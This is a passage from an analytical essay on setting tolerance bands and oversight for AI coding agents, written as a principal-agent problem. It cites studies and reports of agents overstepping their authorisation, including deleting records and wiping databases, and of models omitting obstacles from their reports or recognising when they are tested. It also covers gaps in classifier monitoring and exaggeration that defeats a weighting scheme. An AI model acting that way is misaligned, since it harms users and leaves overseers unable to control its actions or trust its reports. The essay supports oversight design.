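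If the principal limits only the net total of deviations, the executor can offset an overrun on one step by skipping the tests on another. She can prevent this by also limiting the sum of the deviations' absolute values. She should also count related changes as one repair, since an executor could split a large change into small ones to stay under a limit, as officials do with purchases.

Claude Code has a different kind of cumulative limit. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action. This catches an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but it would miss one that makes a hundred small, permitted changes that together amount to a different plan.

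### How well the assumptions fit

A band on cost, like a company's spending limit, can miss cheap actions that do great harm. In the standard model, an executor that spends exactly $10,000 and deletes the customer records has a loss of zero. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on testing programming agents, cites recent incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude Code from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and from making deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress.

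Anthropic's study of autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible, based on Claude's own classifications. At that rate, a plan with 500 actions would still contain four. The executor therefore needs, like the plant manager, a list of actions that require approval whatever they cost. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, and Claude Code already makes a similar distinction. It lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier, because the user can review those edits in the version history. It sends riskier actions to the classifier.

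The bias may depend on how the principal words the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents given harmless tasks also do things the user never authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports results from a benchmark of this kind with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. A principal who measures bias with carefully worded instructions will set the band too wide for steps she describes vaguely.

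It can also change from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are the company's own figures, but they are still a good reason to measure again after every update.

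Many executors may be copies of one model, and then their errors don't average out. If 100 executors each manage a $1,000 step and have independent biases of 5% up or down, the errors typically add up to about $500. If all 100 share the same bias, the errors add up to $5,000. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, three of four agents asked to tidy up destroyed the same old settings file. A company that runs many copies therefore needs a limit on their combined deviations, but it can learn about all of them by testing one.

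Pressure to finish could increase the executor's bias as a step gets harder. Suppose the bias is 5% when no extra spending is justified and rises by one percentage point for every four points of justified extra cost. The cap should then fall from 15% to 13.3%. The best cap depends on the bias at the point where the cap begins to bind, so the principal should test the executor on hard steps, because an average over easy ones would mislead her. Developers face this tension in training. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles.

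Finally, the formulas assume that the executor cannot exceed the band. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests in which it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. A company can enforce a spending cap outside the executor by having its payment system refuse larger sums, but a limit such as "change nothing that other teams use" requires judgment about each action. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

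Principals also remove limits themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures from mid-2026.

### Proposals for adjustable authority

Since the inputs vary so much, several researchers propose adjusting an AI system's authority as it works. Tomašev and colleagues would match oversight to features of the task, including how critical and uncertain it is, how easy the result is to verify, and whether it is reversible. They also ask how many agents one person can supervise without tiring, a question to which Anthropic's planted commands provide a partial answer. Their framework also covers chains of agents that delegate to one another, but it doesn't give a formula for the width of a tolerance band.

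Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, uses a weight instead of a limit. The organisation carries out a mixture of the AI's recommendation and a reference from an independently validated process:

$$u^{\text{Exec}}=\alpha\,u^{\text{AI}}+(1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}.$$

The AI decides at α = 1, and the organisation ignores it at α = 0. Dixon's policy adjusts α as evidence about the system accumulates, and relies on outside validation rather than the system's own stated confidence.

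For the plan step, suppose the principal takes the planned cost as the reference and applies a fixed weight α to the difference between the executor's figure and that cost. The average loss is then (1 − α)²*w*²/3 + α²*b*². The best weight is about 0.84, which gives a loss of 21.1, almost the same as the 20.8 under the best band. But unlike a cap, a weight can be defeated by exaggeration. An executor that expects the principal to scale down its figure can ask for proportionately more and get exactly what it wanted, which brings the loss back to 25.

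Dixon compared the adaptive policy with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight toward the reference scored higher. The scores use Dixon's own measure of good governance, so they are weak evidence about how the policy would work in a company.

### Which inputs a principal can estimate now

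A company with records of past projects could estimate most of the inputs today.

| Input | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Range of justified deviations | Have independent reviewers judge what past steps should have cost | The next plan may be unlike the old ones |
| Executor's information | Rerun past steps with only the facts known at the time, and compare its estimates with the reviewers' | Reviewers know how things turned out |
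| Bias | Run the executor without limits on cases the principal has already decided | It may behave differently in a test |
| Cost of review | Record reviewers' time | The cost rises when they are busy |
| Quality of review | Plant known errors among the requests | Reviewers may start to expect them |
| Irreversible harm | Test in a copy of the real system and grade what goes wrong | The worst cases are rare |

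The gap between the executor's choice and the reviewers' figure reflects both bias and ignorance. In the example with the unpredictable supplier, the typical gap is about 11%, although the bias is 5%. If the bias is always upward, the principal can average the gaps over many similar steps, which cancels out the supplier's effect and leaves the bias. If the bias varies in direction, she has to group the cases by whatever seems to change the direction, such as the wording of the task.

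For actions without a price, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores separately how far an agent exceeded what the user authorised and how serious the unauthorised actions were, including whether they were reversible. This distinguishes a sweeping but harmless rewrite from a single disastrous deletion. The scores aren't percentages of a planned cost, so the principal still has to decide how much harm each level represents. *SNARE* covers 10,000 audited runs on scenarios built to bring out overeager behaviour. Such tests are good for finding an executor's worst habits but would exaggerate its average bias on ordinary work.

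The principal should take her data from invoices and system logs, not from the executor's own account. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, the two GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles they met when they report on their work. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so its bias could be smaller in a test than at work.

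Rare harm is the hardest input to estimate. An executor that does something irreversible and unauthorised in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without doing so. So 300 clean runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean about ten such actions a year at a company that runs 1,000 plans a year.
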